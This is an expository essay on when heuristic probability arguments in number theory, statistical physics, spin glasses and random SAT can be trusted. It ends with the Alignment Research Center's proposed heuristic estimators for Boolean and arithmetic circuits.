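Counting gives the opposite answer. There are about H³ ways to choose three numbers up to H. Their fourth powers add up to a number of order H⁴, and about one number in 4H³ of that size is a fourth power. Each doubling of H therefore adds about the same small expected number of solutions, so the expected total grows without limit but extremely slowly. The same holds for every power in Euler's conjecture, and for two cubes that sum to a cube. Erdős and Ulam proved the corresponding result for their random sequences, where all these cases lie exactly on the boundary between finitely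 and infinitely many solutions and have infinitely many.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct* concludes that Euler's conjecture should have been expected to fail, and finds it surprising that Fermat's theorem holds for cubes. But specialists did not treat the count as decisive. Erdős and Ulam themselves wrote that, as far as they knew, each power might have only finitely many exceptions to Euler's conjecture.

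The first exception came from a computer search by Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin in 1966:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

For fourth powers, Morgan Ward had found no solution whose largest number was at most 10,000, and by 1967 Lander, Parkin and John Selfridge had extended the search to 220,000, also without finding one. This was weak evidence for Euler's conjecture, because the uncorrected count gives about 1.25 expected solutions in that range, and a search would then find none about 29% of the time.

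Elkies settled the matter, in a paper published in 1988, by reducing the problem to finding rational points on elliptic curves. His first solution had 20,615,673 as its largest number, and he proved that there are infinitely many more. Roger Frye then searched by computer for about 100 hours and found the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

The 1967 search had stopped a little over halfway to the smallest solution. Bernstein later listed all seven solutions up to 21 million, leaving out multiples of smaller ones, whereas the uncorrected heuristic count gives fewer than two. Elliptic curves explain why there are no solutions with cubes, and Elkies used them to produce infinitely many with fourth powers.

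A long search can establish little in such borderline cases, as a related equation shows. In *The Diophantine Equation x^4 + 2y^4 = z^4 + 4w^4*, Elsenhans and Jahnel (2005) searched all values up to 2.5 million and found essentially one nontrivial solution. All four of its numbers exceed 1.1 million, so a search up to a million would have found none.

### When counting can be trusted

Elkies finds it remarkable how often such a naive count gives the right answer, and he lists several ways it can fail. Remainders may exclude every solution. By the count, x² + y² = 3z² should have as many solutions as x² + y² = z², but it has none except x = y = z = 0, because the remainders on division by 3 lead to a contradiction. Such obstructions are usually easy to find. An algebraic construction that produces solutions from other numbers is harder to rule out, and can make solutions far more common than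 the count suggests.

Pomerance (2016), in *Why the ABC conjecture*, gives an example with mixed exponents where the count fails. The count suggests that a sum of two powers is a third power only finitely often if all the exponents are at least 4, but there are infinitely many such equations. One is 17⁴ + 34⁴ = 17⁵, and replacing 17 = 2⁴ + 1 with 2ᵏ + 1 gives another, with exponents k, k and k + 1, for every larger k. The numbers in each of these equations share a factor. If shared factors are excluded, theorems of Faltings and of Darmon and Granville show that there are only finitely many solutions for any fixed choice of three exponents that are at least 4.

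The abc conjecture is a more general claim of the same kind, and counting supports it. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The *radical* of abc is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. The radical can be smaller than c, as in 1 + 8 = 9, where it is 2 × 3 = 6, but the conjecture is that it is rarely much smaller. More exactly, for any ε > 0, only finitely many triples have a radical below c^(1−ε).

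Pomerance's argument for it has three steps.

1. Few numbers are built from small primes repeated many times. The count of numbers up to x with a radical of at most y is not much more than y.
2. For an exception with c of about size x, the radicals of a, b and c must multiply to less than about x^(1−ε). The number of triples to choose from is therefore at most about x^(1−ε/2), where the weaker exponent leaves room for the "not much more" in the first step.
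3. *Assume* that c is unrelated to a + b. The chance that they are equal is then of the order of 1/x, so the expected number of exceptions near x is about x^(−ε/2). Adding this up for x = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on gives a finite total.

The abc conjecture would imply that Fermat's equation has only finitely many solutions without common factors for each n ≥ 4. The radical of aⁿbⁿcⁿ is at most abc, which is less than c³, and the conjecture allows a radical that small compared with cⁿ in only finitely many cases. This argument doesn't work for n = 3, so the conjecture leaves that case undecided.

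The same reasoning applied to four terms gives a false result. Pomerance starts from the identity

(x − 1)⁵ + 10(x² + 1)² − 8 = (x + 1)⁵

and takes x to be one less than a power of 11. The right-hand side then has 11 as its only prime factor, and the radical of all four terms stays near the 0.6th power of the largest. This gives infinitely many exceptions where counting allows only finitely many. Andrew Granville has conjectured that infinite families of exceptions always come from polynomial identities like this one.

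For three terms, Mason's theorem rules out such identities. The theorem, proved in 1983, is the polynomial counterpart of the abc conjecture, and Elkies points out that it leaves no hope of disproving the conjecture with a polynomial identity. The abc heuristic therefore has support that the count for cubes never had, because mathematicians have proved that the most obvious kind of hidden structure is absent, though other kinds remain possible.

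### Whether the cubes discredit the method

The objection to the method is that, as with pairs of consecutive primes, nothing in the calculation indicated the error. The arguments for two cubes and for three fourth powers have the same form and the same slowly growing total, yet the conclusion is false for the cubes and true for the fourth powers. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge of elliptic curves, which the count does not use.

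A very small probability does not protect against this. In an unpublished paper, the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance that Fermat's last theorem was false at "certainly less than 10⁻²⁰⁰". Cook (2011), in *Feynman Fermat and Picard*, calls the argument creative but "ultimately nonsensical". The arithmetic behind such a number is reasonable. For exponents over 100, no value of a below 146 has an nth power in its range, and the count above, with the same rounding down, gives about 10⁻²¹⁶ for all those exponents together. But this estimate covers only solutions that arise by chance, and one unnoticed identity could have invalidated it.

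Christiano and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that the argument states its mistaken assumption openly and a further argument overturned it, as defeasible reasoning allows. They call the revision much more dramatic than the others but distinctive to this equation, and they note that the identity was found centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem. Their defence fits the view in Gowers's *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023) that mathematicians' probabilities refer less to the truth of a statement than to how likely it is that a reason for it exists. On this reading, the 100% for cubes reflects a belief that nothing prevents a solution, and descent showed that something does.

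The defence is sound but incomplete, because the revision from 1 to 0 needed more than the identity. The identity shows only that any solution would belong to an infinite family. This removes the grounds for certainty but doesn't settle whether solutions exist. The descent, which is a proof, showed that there are none. The cubes therefore show that a proof can overturn a heuristic estimate, which nobody doubted. They are poor evidence that heuristic arguments can correct one another when no proof is available, as ARC needs them to. The successive estimates for fourth powers are better evidence, since most of those corrections were themselves heuristic.

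## Colliding balls, spin glasses and the physicist's standard of rigour

Theoretical physicists often accept derivations that a mathematics journal would reject. They may swap the order of two limits, or drop a term that looks small, without proving the step is harmless. They trust the result if the method has worked on similar problems, if it gives the known answer in simple cases and, above all, if it agrees with experiments or simulations. Establishing a mathematical claim *to physics standards of rigour* means supporting it with an argument of this kind. Such an argument is defeasible, like those for twin primes and Fermat's equation.

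### Fifteen balls on a table

Christiano and colleagues work through an argument of this kind about a frictionless pool table, 2 metres by 1 metre, with a line dividing it into two square halves. Fifteen balls, each with a radius of 1 centimetre, start at random places in the left half, each moving at 1 metre per second in a random direction. They lose no energy when they collide. The problem is to find the probability that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds.

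It takes 60 numbers to describe the table at any moment, because each ball has two coordinates of position and two of velocity. The starting distribution over these 60 numbers is simple, but collisions soon make it far too complicated to write down. Christiano and colleagues therefore presume that different balls are independent at every moment, while keeping track of how a single ball's position is related to its own velocity. All the balls start with the same distribution, so one distribution over four numbers now describes every ball. They update it in short time steps:

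1. Move the ball in a straight line, and reflect it if it reaches a wall.
2. Work out the chance that it hits another ball during the step. *Assume* that the other ball's position and velocity follow the same four-number distribution, independently of the first ball's, and multiply by 14 because there are 14 other balls.
3. If there is a collision, replace the ball's velocity with the one that the laws of motion give, weighting each possible collision by its probability.

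The chance that a given ball is in the left half approaches one half exponentially fast, and after 20 seconds it is extremely close. Presuming independence again, Christiano and colleagues put the probability that most of the 15 balls are in the left half at 50%. The amount of work doesn't depend on the number of balls, so the same method would apply to 10²⁰ gas molecules, far too many to simulate.

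The calculation overlooks some unusual starting positions. Suppose that all the balls start moving almost parallel to the dividing line, in separate lanes. As long as they stay in their lanes, they don't collide, and they all remain in the left half. A ball whose direction is off by a small angle θ drifts sideways by about θt metres in t seconds, so it stays in its lane until time t only if θ is below some constant divided by t. The chance of this is proportional to 1/t for one ball and to 1/t¹⁵ for all 15.

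The presumption of independence misses these cases because it assumes that every pair of balls has a new chance to collide at each step, even if their paths never cross. Its estimate of the bias towards the left half shrinks exponentially, so it eventually falls below 1/t¹⁵. After a long enough time, the missed cases account for most of the true bias. At 20 seconds they make no practical difference, since 1/20¹⁵ is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and the narrow lanes make the real figure even smaller.

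Balls that all move lengthwise in separate lanes have a similar effect. Each ball takes 4 seconds for a round trip, so after 20 seconds they are all back where they started.

Christiano and colleagues point out that an estimate of this form would be completely wrong about a physical system in which complex life evolves. A proof that the estimate is accurate for a large system would therefore have to show that life is unlikely to arise there.

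### Molecular chaos

Ludwig Boltzmann treated gases in the same way in 1872. His equation describes a gas by a single function f, which gives the density of molecules at each place and velocity. Boltzmann assumed that molecules with velocities v and w collide at a rate proportional to f(v) × f(w), as they would if the two velocities were independent. Physicists call this assumption *molecular chaos*.

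The assumption had early experimental support. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell had used similar reasoning to predict that the viscosity of a gas does not depend on its density. The prediction surprised him, but his own measurements confirmed it a few years later.

Boltzmann's equation implies that the entropy of a gas never decreases. Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards in time, so they should not favour one direction. Suppose that someone reverses the velocity of every ball on the pool table after 20 seconds. Each ball retraces its path, and 20 seconds later all 15 are in the left half. But at the moment of reversal, any one ball, considered alone, still has a nearly random position and direction. The four-number calculation, started from that moment, therefore gives about 50% again, when the right answer is 100%.

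The calculation fails because the reversed velocities are correlated, which the distribution of a single ball cannot show. Collisions correlate the balls, and reversing the velocities turns balls that have just collided into balls that are about to collide. Molecular chaos is a reasonable default for particles that have not interacted before, but it can fail badly for particles with a shared past.

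Kenig (2026) writes in *On particles and waves* that Boltzmann believed his equation followed from Newton's laws only if particles did not collide repeatedly. Two particles that have collided may meet again, directly or through a chain of others, and then they are no longer independent. To justify the equation, mathematicians had to show that such meetings have a negligible effect.

### What Deng, Hani and Ma proved

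Oscar Lanford gave the first proof in 1975, for a gas of hard spheres over a very short time. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, describe that time as a small fraction of the mean free time, the average time between a particle's collisions. In ordinary air the mean free time is less than a billionth of a second. Lanford's method expands the solution into an infinite series, which converges only for such short times.

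Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed the restriction in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024). They consider N hard spheres of diameter ε in unbounded space, initially independent except that they cannot overlap. As N grows, ε shrinks so that, in three dimensions, Nε² stays fixed. Halving the diameter means using four times as many spheres, which together take up half as much volume. The gas becomes ever more dilute, but each sphere still collides at about the same rate.

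Deng, Hani and Ma prove that in this limit Boltzmann's equation holds for as long as it has a sufficiently smooth solution. They also prove that any fixed number of particles remain nearly independent throughout that time. Their true joint distribution differs from the one that independence would give by at most ε^θ in total, where θ is a positive constant. The theorem allows rare exceptions such as separate lanes, because their total probability is small. Reversed gases do not contradict the theorem, because their particles don't start out independent.

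The proof controls the effect of repeated meetings as follows.

1. Divide the whole period into layers so short that a series like Lanford's converges within each one.
2. At the end of each layer, separate the particles that are still independent from the groups that past collisions have linked. Only the linked groups need tracing further back.
3. Draw the history of each group as a graph, with collisions as points and particle paths as lines. The graph contains a loop when particles that already share a history meet again. There are at most about Cᵐmʳ graphs with m collisions and r loops, where C is a constant.
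4. Show that each loop makes a history less likely by a factor of about ε^γ for some positive constant γ, because tiny spheres have to be aimed very precisely to meet again.

The proof keeps m below a power of ln(1/ε), so each extra loop multiplies the number of possible histories by at most such a power. The factor ε^γ shrinks faster than any power of ln(1/ε) grows, and the short layers compensate for Cᵐ. The combined effect of all the linked histories therefore tends to zero. Bodineau and colleagues consider the bound in the fourth step the major breakthrough, because one coincidence can force several loops at once, which makes it hard to gain a small factor for each.

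*Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) extends the result to a periodic box in two or three dimensions, where a particle that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. A fixed number of spheres in unbounded space can collide only a limited number of times before they fly apart, but there is no such limit in the periodic box, so this part of the proof needed a new method. Deng, Hani and Ma then let the collision rate grow and combine their theorem with earlier results to derive the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. They say that this completes the programme David Hilbert set out in 1900 for deriving the laws of fluids from the motion of atoms by way of Boltzmann's theory.

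These theorems concern a limit and imply very little about any particular gas. In the periodic case, the collision rate multiplied by the elapsed time must stay well below √(ln ln(1/ε)). For spheres a ten-billionth as wide as the box, roughly the size of a molecule in a box one metre across, that bound is only about 1.8.

Specialists have received the work on the Boltzmann equation very well. The International Mathematical Union's *Fields Medals 2026* (2026) names the derivation for rarefied gases in the citation for Deng's Fields Medal, and Deng and Hani also received a Clay Research Award for it. However, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Yu Deng* page describes the wider problem of deriving large-scale laws from microscopic models as "essentially unsolved".

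Opinions differ more about the fluid equations. Kenig presents the two papers as a rigorous proof of both steps for a rarefied gas. Bodineau and colleagues are more reserved about the 2025 preprint. They note that it requires strong smoothness assumptions, which shock waves violate, and that a direct derivation for gases that are not dilute is "far from being understood". The *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"* (2025) argues that the result describes a rescaled gas, not a true fluid, and that Hilbert's problem therefore remains open in full generality. These objections concern the theorem's scope and do not weaken the case for molecular chaos in a dilute gas.

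### An entropy below zero

Unlike Boltzmann's assumption, which is right for dilute gases, an assumption that physicists made in the theory of spin glasses turned out to be wrong. They found the correction more than twenty years before anyone proved that it was right.

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point opposite ways, with no regular pattern. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed an idealized model in 1975, in "Solvable model of a spin-glass". The model has N spins sᵢ, each equal to +1 or −1. Every pair of spins i and j has a random coupling Jᵢⱼ, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1/N. The energy of a configuration is minus the sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs. How low the energy per spin can go when N is large is a purely mathematical question.

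To answer it, physicists start with Z, a sum over all 2ᴺ configurations in which those with lower energy count for more, especially at low temperatures. They need the average of ln Z over the random couplings. This is hard to calculate directly, so Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the *replica method*:

1. Replace ln Z with (Zⁿ − 1)/n, which tends to ln Z as n tends to 0.
2. For whole numbers n, treat Zⁿ as describing n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same couplings. Calculate its average for large N.
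3. *Assume* that the resulting formula also holds when n is not a whole number, and let n tend to 0.
4. *Assume* that all the replicas are alike, so that any two of them resemble each other to the same degree.

At temperature zero this gives a lowest energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.798 per spin, and an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16 per spin. The entropy can't be negative, because it is the logarithm of the number of configurations available to the system, and there is always at least one. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed this themselves and suspected that the error came from the way they had exchanged the limits. In 1978 they published computer simulations that put the lowest energy at about −0.76 per spin.

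In the same year, Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless traced the problem to the fourth step by showing that the symmetric solution is unstable at low temperatures. Giorgio Parisi found the correction in 1979. He divided the replicas into groups, the groups into smaller groups, and so on without end. Replicas that share a smaller group resemble each other more closely. Taken literally, this makes little sense, because the number of replicas tends to 0. But the resulting formula gives an entropy of zero at temperature zero and a lowest energy of about −0.763, which agrees with the simulations. Physicists later interpreted the groups as a hierarchy of low-energy states, arranged like a family tree.

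The proof came in two halves and did not use the replica method. In a 2003 paper, Francesco Guerra gradually transformed the model into a simpler one that he could solve, and showed that the error along the way always has the same sign. This proves that the lowest energy per spin cannot be below Parisi's value in the limit of large N. In 2006 Michel Talagrand published a proof that the two are equal and that Parisi's formula is correct at every temperature.

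The impossible entropy was a useful warning, which heuristic arguments often lack. ARC's algorithm for circuits sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1, which are obvious errors, but the count for a³ + b³ = c³ gave a false answer that looked reasonable. Even for spin glasses, checking the entropy doesn't always reveal the error. The symmetric solution is already wrong just below the temperature at which the model's behaviour changes, but its entropy there is still positive, at about 0.44 per spin.

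### Random formulas with no solution

Physicists have applied the same ideas to a problem in computer science. An instance of random k-SAT has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of randomly chosen conditions, called clauses, that each involve k of the variables. For k = 3, a clause might require that "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses. The answer depends mainly on α, the number of clauses per variable.

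A simple count gives a first estimate. There are 2ⁿ assignments, and each satisfies a random clause on three variables with probability 7/8, so the expected number that satisfy every clause is 2ⁿ × (7/8)^(αn). This number tends to zero when α is above about 5.19, but physicists predict that solutions disappear at a much lower value, about 4.267. With 1,000 variables and α = 4.5, the expected number of solutions is about 10⁴⁰, yet almost every formula should have none. The average is so large because a few exceptional formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. This is an extreme case of the gap between an expected number and a probability seen earlier with SHA-256.

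The figure of 4.267 comes from the *cavity method*, which Marc Mézard, Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina applied to the problem in 2002. In its simplest form, the method removes one variable and presumes that the variables it shared clauses with are then independent. This is plausible because in a large random formula those variables are usually connected only through long chains of other clauses. Near the threshold, however, solutions fall into separate clusters, and the value of one variable gives information about which cluster a solution belongs to. The method therefore presumes independence only within each cluster, much as in Tao's advanced heuristic. Christiano and colleagues cite a paper by Mézard and Zecchina on this problem as an example of a heuristic argument.

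Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun announced a proof of the predicted threshold in 2015, for every k above some large, unspecified constant. For such k, the simple count gives a threshold of about 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.35, while the true value is about 2ᵏ ln 2 − 0.85. The errors in both approximations vanish as k grows. The upper bound comes from a version of Guerra's method. For the lower bound, they counted clusters instead of individual solutions, so that a few very large clusters could not distort the count.

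Their theorem is strong evidence for the cavity method, but it does not cover k = 3. For k = 3, mathematicians have proved only that solutions almost always exist when α is below about 3.52 and almost never exist when α is above about 4.49. The predicted threshold of 4.267 still rests on the physicists' argument, simulations, and the method's success for large k.

### Whether mathematics should accept a second standard

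By the early 1990s, physicists' arguments were producing results in pure mathematics as well. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues used string theory to predict how many curves of each degree lie on a certain three-dimensional space. For degree 3 they predicted 317,206,375. The mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme had calculated 2,682,549,425 by accepted methods. They then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number.

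Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn responded to this trend in 1993 with "Theoretical mathematics: toward a cultural synthesis of mathematics and theoretical physics". They compared speculative mathematics to theoretical physics, and proof to the experiments that test it. They valued speculation but warned that it could do damage when people presented it as established. Later researchers might build on false results, or avoid supplying a missing proof if the person who announced the theorem had already received the credit. Jaffe and Quinn cited the Italian school of algebraic geometry, whose informal methods had left the field with unreliable results in the early twentieth century. They proposed that authors clearly label speculative work and that mathematicians reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplies the proof.

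They also criticized William Thurston for announcing a far-reaching theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a full proof. Thurston replied in 1994 with "On proof and progress in mathematics". He argued that mathematicians should aim to advance human understanding, and that counting theorems and assigning credit for them measures this poorly. Early in his career he had proved a series of results about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and other mathematicians had then left the subject. He had therefore put more effort into explaining his later ideas so that others could use them. He also thought mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments.

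The same journal printed shorter replies from more than a dozen mathematicians and physicists. Michael Atiyah agreed with many of the details but found the general attitude too authoritarian and feared it would discourage new ideas. Saunders Mac Lane defended proof as the basis of mathematics and saw no need to imitate experimental physics.

The history of spin glasses supports part of Jaffe and Quinn's case. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick called their model "solvable" in the title of their paper, although their solution was wrong at low temperatures. But the fear that an early announcement would deprive later work of recognition proved unfounded in this field, since Parisi shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2021 and Talagrand won the Abel Prize in 2024.

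Doron Zeilberger went much further than Jaffe and Quinn in another 1993 article, "Theorems for a price". He predicted that computers would eventually make complete certainty available but expensive, and that mathematicians would often settle for less. He imagined a future paper that showed Goldbach's conjecture to be true with probability greater than 0.99999 and estimated that a complete proof would cost 10 billion dollars. He called this kind of mathematics *semi-rigorous*. George Andrews replied with "The death of proof? Semi-rigorous mathematics? You've got to be kidding!"

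Whether such a probability means anything depends on how it is derived. Suppose two polynomials of degree at most 1,000 give the same value at a random whole number between 1 and a billion. Different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so the test would miss a difference with a probability of at most one in a million. That bound is a theorem, so no later discovery about the polynomials can overturn it. No comparable theorem supports a probability for Goldbach's conjecture. A heuristic count can give a probability very close to 1, but only within a model that treats the primes as random.

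### Judgement and rules

ARC is as willing as any physicist to use unproved assumptions, but wants to choose them differently. Physicists rely heavily on experiment to decide which assumptions to accept. The simulations of 1978 helped to show that −0.798 was wrong, and agreement with them was one of the main reasons to believe Parisi's solution. ARC wants a deductive estimator, which researchers could test by experiment but whose arguments would not include experimental results.

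Physicists also rely on trained judgement about which assumptions suit which problems, as number theorists do when they use Cramér's model of the primes. Christiano and colleagues would like to derive such models from simpler principles instead of adding each to a long list of "heuristic axioms".

It is hard to decide which corrections to allow. Suppose an argument could add any proved fact about the primes to Cramér's model and then treat the primes as random in all other respects. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone could make the model support any conclusion by choosing which facts to add. A number theorist would recognize a contrived choice, but a program needs a rule for rejecting it.

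Parisi's correction would be a hard test for such a rule. In 1979 the main reasons to accept it were that it removed the impossible entropy and matched the simulations. Nobody could yet derive the hierarchy of groups from the definition of the model. An estimator that did not use the simulations would have needed another basis for selecting Parisi's scheme over the many other ways of dividing up the replicas.

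The pool table is an easier test. A computer can already do the four-number calculation, but there is no general rule by which a program would change its estimate by the right amount once someone points out the separate lanes or the reversed velocities.

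## Boolean circuits: the attempt to write down the rules

A program that could revise its estimates by such a rule, for any quantity and any argument, would be a *heuristic estimator*. Christiano and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, listed six properties that an estimator should have, and proposed a simple class of problems on which to develop one. The best candidate they could construct has five of the six properties, but it can estimate the average of a square to be negative, which violates one of the most basic.

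### From proof checker to estimator

A proof checker returns a verdict on a statement, while a heuristic estimator returns a best guess at the value of a quantity. The estimator's inputs are the quantity, written as a formal expression, and a set of arguments. It can also assess a statement by estimating a quantity that equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, in which case the best guess is a probability. Both programs only have to process arguments that people or other programs supply, not find them.

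An estimator always gives a number, even when it has no arguments, and this default estimate can be very poor. For example, a program could multiply the probabilities of statements joined by "and", and treat "for every n" as infinitely many statements joined this way. It would then give probability 0 to almost any claim about all whole numbers until someone supplied an argument.

A checker needs only one valid proof, but an estimator has to take a set of arguments, because any of them may overturn another. For consecutive primes, the argument from divisibility by 2 corrects an assumption behind the density estimate, so averaging the two results would make no sense. The estimator has to combine the arguments themselves, which has turned out to be the hardest part of the problem.

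### Six properties

Christiano and colleagues want the output of an estimator to behave like an expected value, to respond to arguments, and to follow the presumption of independence when the arguments leave a gap. They ask for the following:

1. *Constants.* The estimate of a number that is written out, such as 2, is that number, whatever the arguments. (This does not cover 2 × 2, which still needs a calculation.)
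2. *Linearity.* The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. True expected values always add up in this way, whether or not X and Y are related.
3. *Respect for proofs.* Anyone with a proof that X is at least 0 can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it.
4. *Indifference to irrelevant arguments.* Adding an argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
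5. *Indifference to order and repetition.* Only the set of arguments matters, so nobody can strengthen a case by making the same point twice or by speaking last.
6. *Presumption of independence.* If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

Together with linearity, the third property forces the estimates of X and Y to be equal whenever X and Y are provably equal, because the proof also shows that neither X − Y nor Y − X is negative. How strong the property is depends on the proof system, and Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to respect as many proofs as possible.

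They state the fourth and sixth properties only informally. Nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think that X and Y are related", so whether an estimator has these properties is partly a matter of judgement. They deliberately left out a seventh property, that every argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a valid argument can by chance make the estimate worse.

Some simple estimators fail badly. Christiano and colleagues describe one that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds as arguments and returns the midpoint of the best bounds proved. It respects proofs, and the order of the arguments doesn't affect its estimate. But suppose that A and B are each either 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. The best bounds on AB are then 0 and 1, so the estimator returns 1/2 for AB. It also returns 1/2 for A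 and for B, so the presumption of independence would give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The program also returns 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), as it does for AB. Exactly one of these four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so they add up to 1. The four estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity. More arguments would not help, since the program accepts only proofs and there are no more to find.

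### The probability that a circuit outputs 1

Number theory is a difficult place to start looking for a better estimator, because its arguments involve infinite sets and abstract definitions. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed the more limited problem of estimating the probability that a given circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is a fair coin flip. They compare this to propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or" and "not", and where logicians formalised proof before extending it to statements about all numbers. The circuit problem is to estimate how likely an expression is to be true, rather than to determine whether it is true for every input.

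Trying all 2ⁿ settings of n input bits always gives the exact probability, but this is infeasible for even a hundred bits. No fast general method is known. For the random formulas of the previous section, written as circuits, it can be hard even to tell whether the probability is above zero.

It is often clear how an estimator should respond to an argument about a circuit. Suppose someone proves that the output is 1 exactly when k intermediate bits are all 1, and that each of these bits is 1 half the time. If no relation between the bits is known, the estimate should be about 2⁻ᵏ. If someone then proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double, because there is effectively one fewer condition to meet.

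The circuit (z₁ AND z₂) XOR (z₂ AND z₃) is a small example. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, so each AND gate here outputs 1 with probability 1/4. XOR outputs 1 if its inputs differ. If the two AND gates were independent, the first would output 1 and the second 0 with probability 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, and the reverse would be equally likely. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 is therefore 3/8.

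The true probability is 1/4. Both gates take z₂ as an input. If z₂ is 0, both output 0 and so does the circuit. If z₂ is 1, the gates copy z₁ and z₃, which differ half the time. Treating the gates as independent implies that both output 1 with probability 1/16, but the correct probability is 1/8, because both output 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1. Replacing 1/16 with 1/8 corrects the estimate. The circuit outputs 1 when exactly one gate does, which has probability 1/4 + 1/4 − 2 × 1/8 = 1/4.

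### Means, covariances and cumulants

To make such corrections systematically, Christiano and colleagues work with *arithmetic circuits*, which add and multiply real numbers. These can simulate Boolean circuits, because for bits x and y, x AND y equals xy, and x XOR y equals x + y − 2xy. Their algorithms work through the circuit from the inputs, one operation at a time, using estimates for earlier values to calculate estimates for later ones.

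The simplest, *mean propagation*, tracks only the average of each value. It adds the averages for a sum, which is always correct, and multiplies them for a product, which is the presumption of independence. The estimate of 3/8 arose this way. The method can fail even for a single multiplication. If z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, mean propagation estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

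*Covariance propagation* also tracks the variance of each value and the covariance of each pair. The average of a product xy is then exactly the product of the averages plus the covariance of x and y. The algorithm also needs the covariance of xy with every other value w, which it estimates as

Cov(xy, w) ≈ E[x] × Cov(y, w) + E[y] × Cov(x, w)

This formula is exact when x, y and w follow a joint bell curve, but otherwise it may leave out a relation that involves all three at once. For the example circuit, write A for z₁ AND z₂ and B for z₂ AND z₃. The calculation goes as follows:

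1. The variance of z₂, a fair coin flip, is 1/4.
2. A is z₁ × z₂, and z₁ averages 1/2, so the covariance of A and z₂ is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
3. B is z₂ × z₃, and z₃ averages 1/2, so the covariance of A and B is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16.
4. The average of AB is 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, which gives an output probability of 1/4.

In this case the answer is exact. Tracking every covariance takes time proportional to the square of the number of operations in the circuit, which is slow for a large circuit. Many of the covariances may be negligible, so *sparse* covariance propagation tracks only those on a list and sets the rest to zero. This list is the argument, π. It specifies only which covariances the algorithm should calculate, and contains no assertions or conclusion.

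For the example circuit, a sufficient list is the variance of z₂ and the covariances of A with z₂ and of A with B. Without the covariance of A with z₂, the third step lacks the input it needs and returns 0, and the estimate goes back to 3/8. A good argument therefore has to trace a relation from its source to the point where it affects the estimate. To combine several arguments, the algorithm merges their lists, so order and repetition have no effect.

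Some relations among three or more values do not appear in any pair of them. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z is X XOR Y. Any two of the three are independent, so all their covariances are zero. If all three were independent together, they would all equal 1 with probability 1/8. The actual probability is 0, because Z is 0 when X and Y are both 1.

*Cumulants* measure such relations. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. The cumulant of three variables, written κ(X, Y, Z), is what remains of E[XYZ] after subtracting everything that their means and covariances account for:

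κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

The cumulant of the two coin flips and their XOR is −1/8. Cumulants of more variables follow the same pattern. To recover the average of a product of n variables, one lists every way of dividing them into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adds the results.

This suggests generalizing the presumption of independence by assuming that a cumulant is zero until someone points out a relation among all of its variables together. *Cumulant propagation* applies this assumption throughout a circuit. The list π can now include groups of any size. Choosing the groups well matters much more than it did for pairs, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with their size.

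Christiano and colleagues report that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that using higher cumulants improved the estimates further. But they published no measurements, and they acknowledge that one can easily construct circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate.

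### Squares with a negative average

By their account, cumulant propagation has every one of the six properties except respect for proofs. They illustrate the failure with three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z. The covariance of X and Z is not on the list, so the algorithm sets it to zero. Now consider the average of (X − 2Y + Z)². Multiplying out the square gives

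1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 × Cov(X, Z)

Setting Cov(X, Z) to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, even though a very simple proof shows that a square is never negative.

The default value of zero was impossible from the start. X is almost the same as Y, and Y is almost the same as Z, so X and Z must also be closely related. The two known covariances force the third to lie between 0.62 and 1. The presumption of independence fails in this example because the algorithm had no way to use the two covariances already on the list to rule out zero, not because any information was missing.

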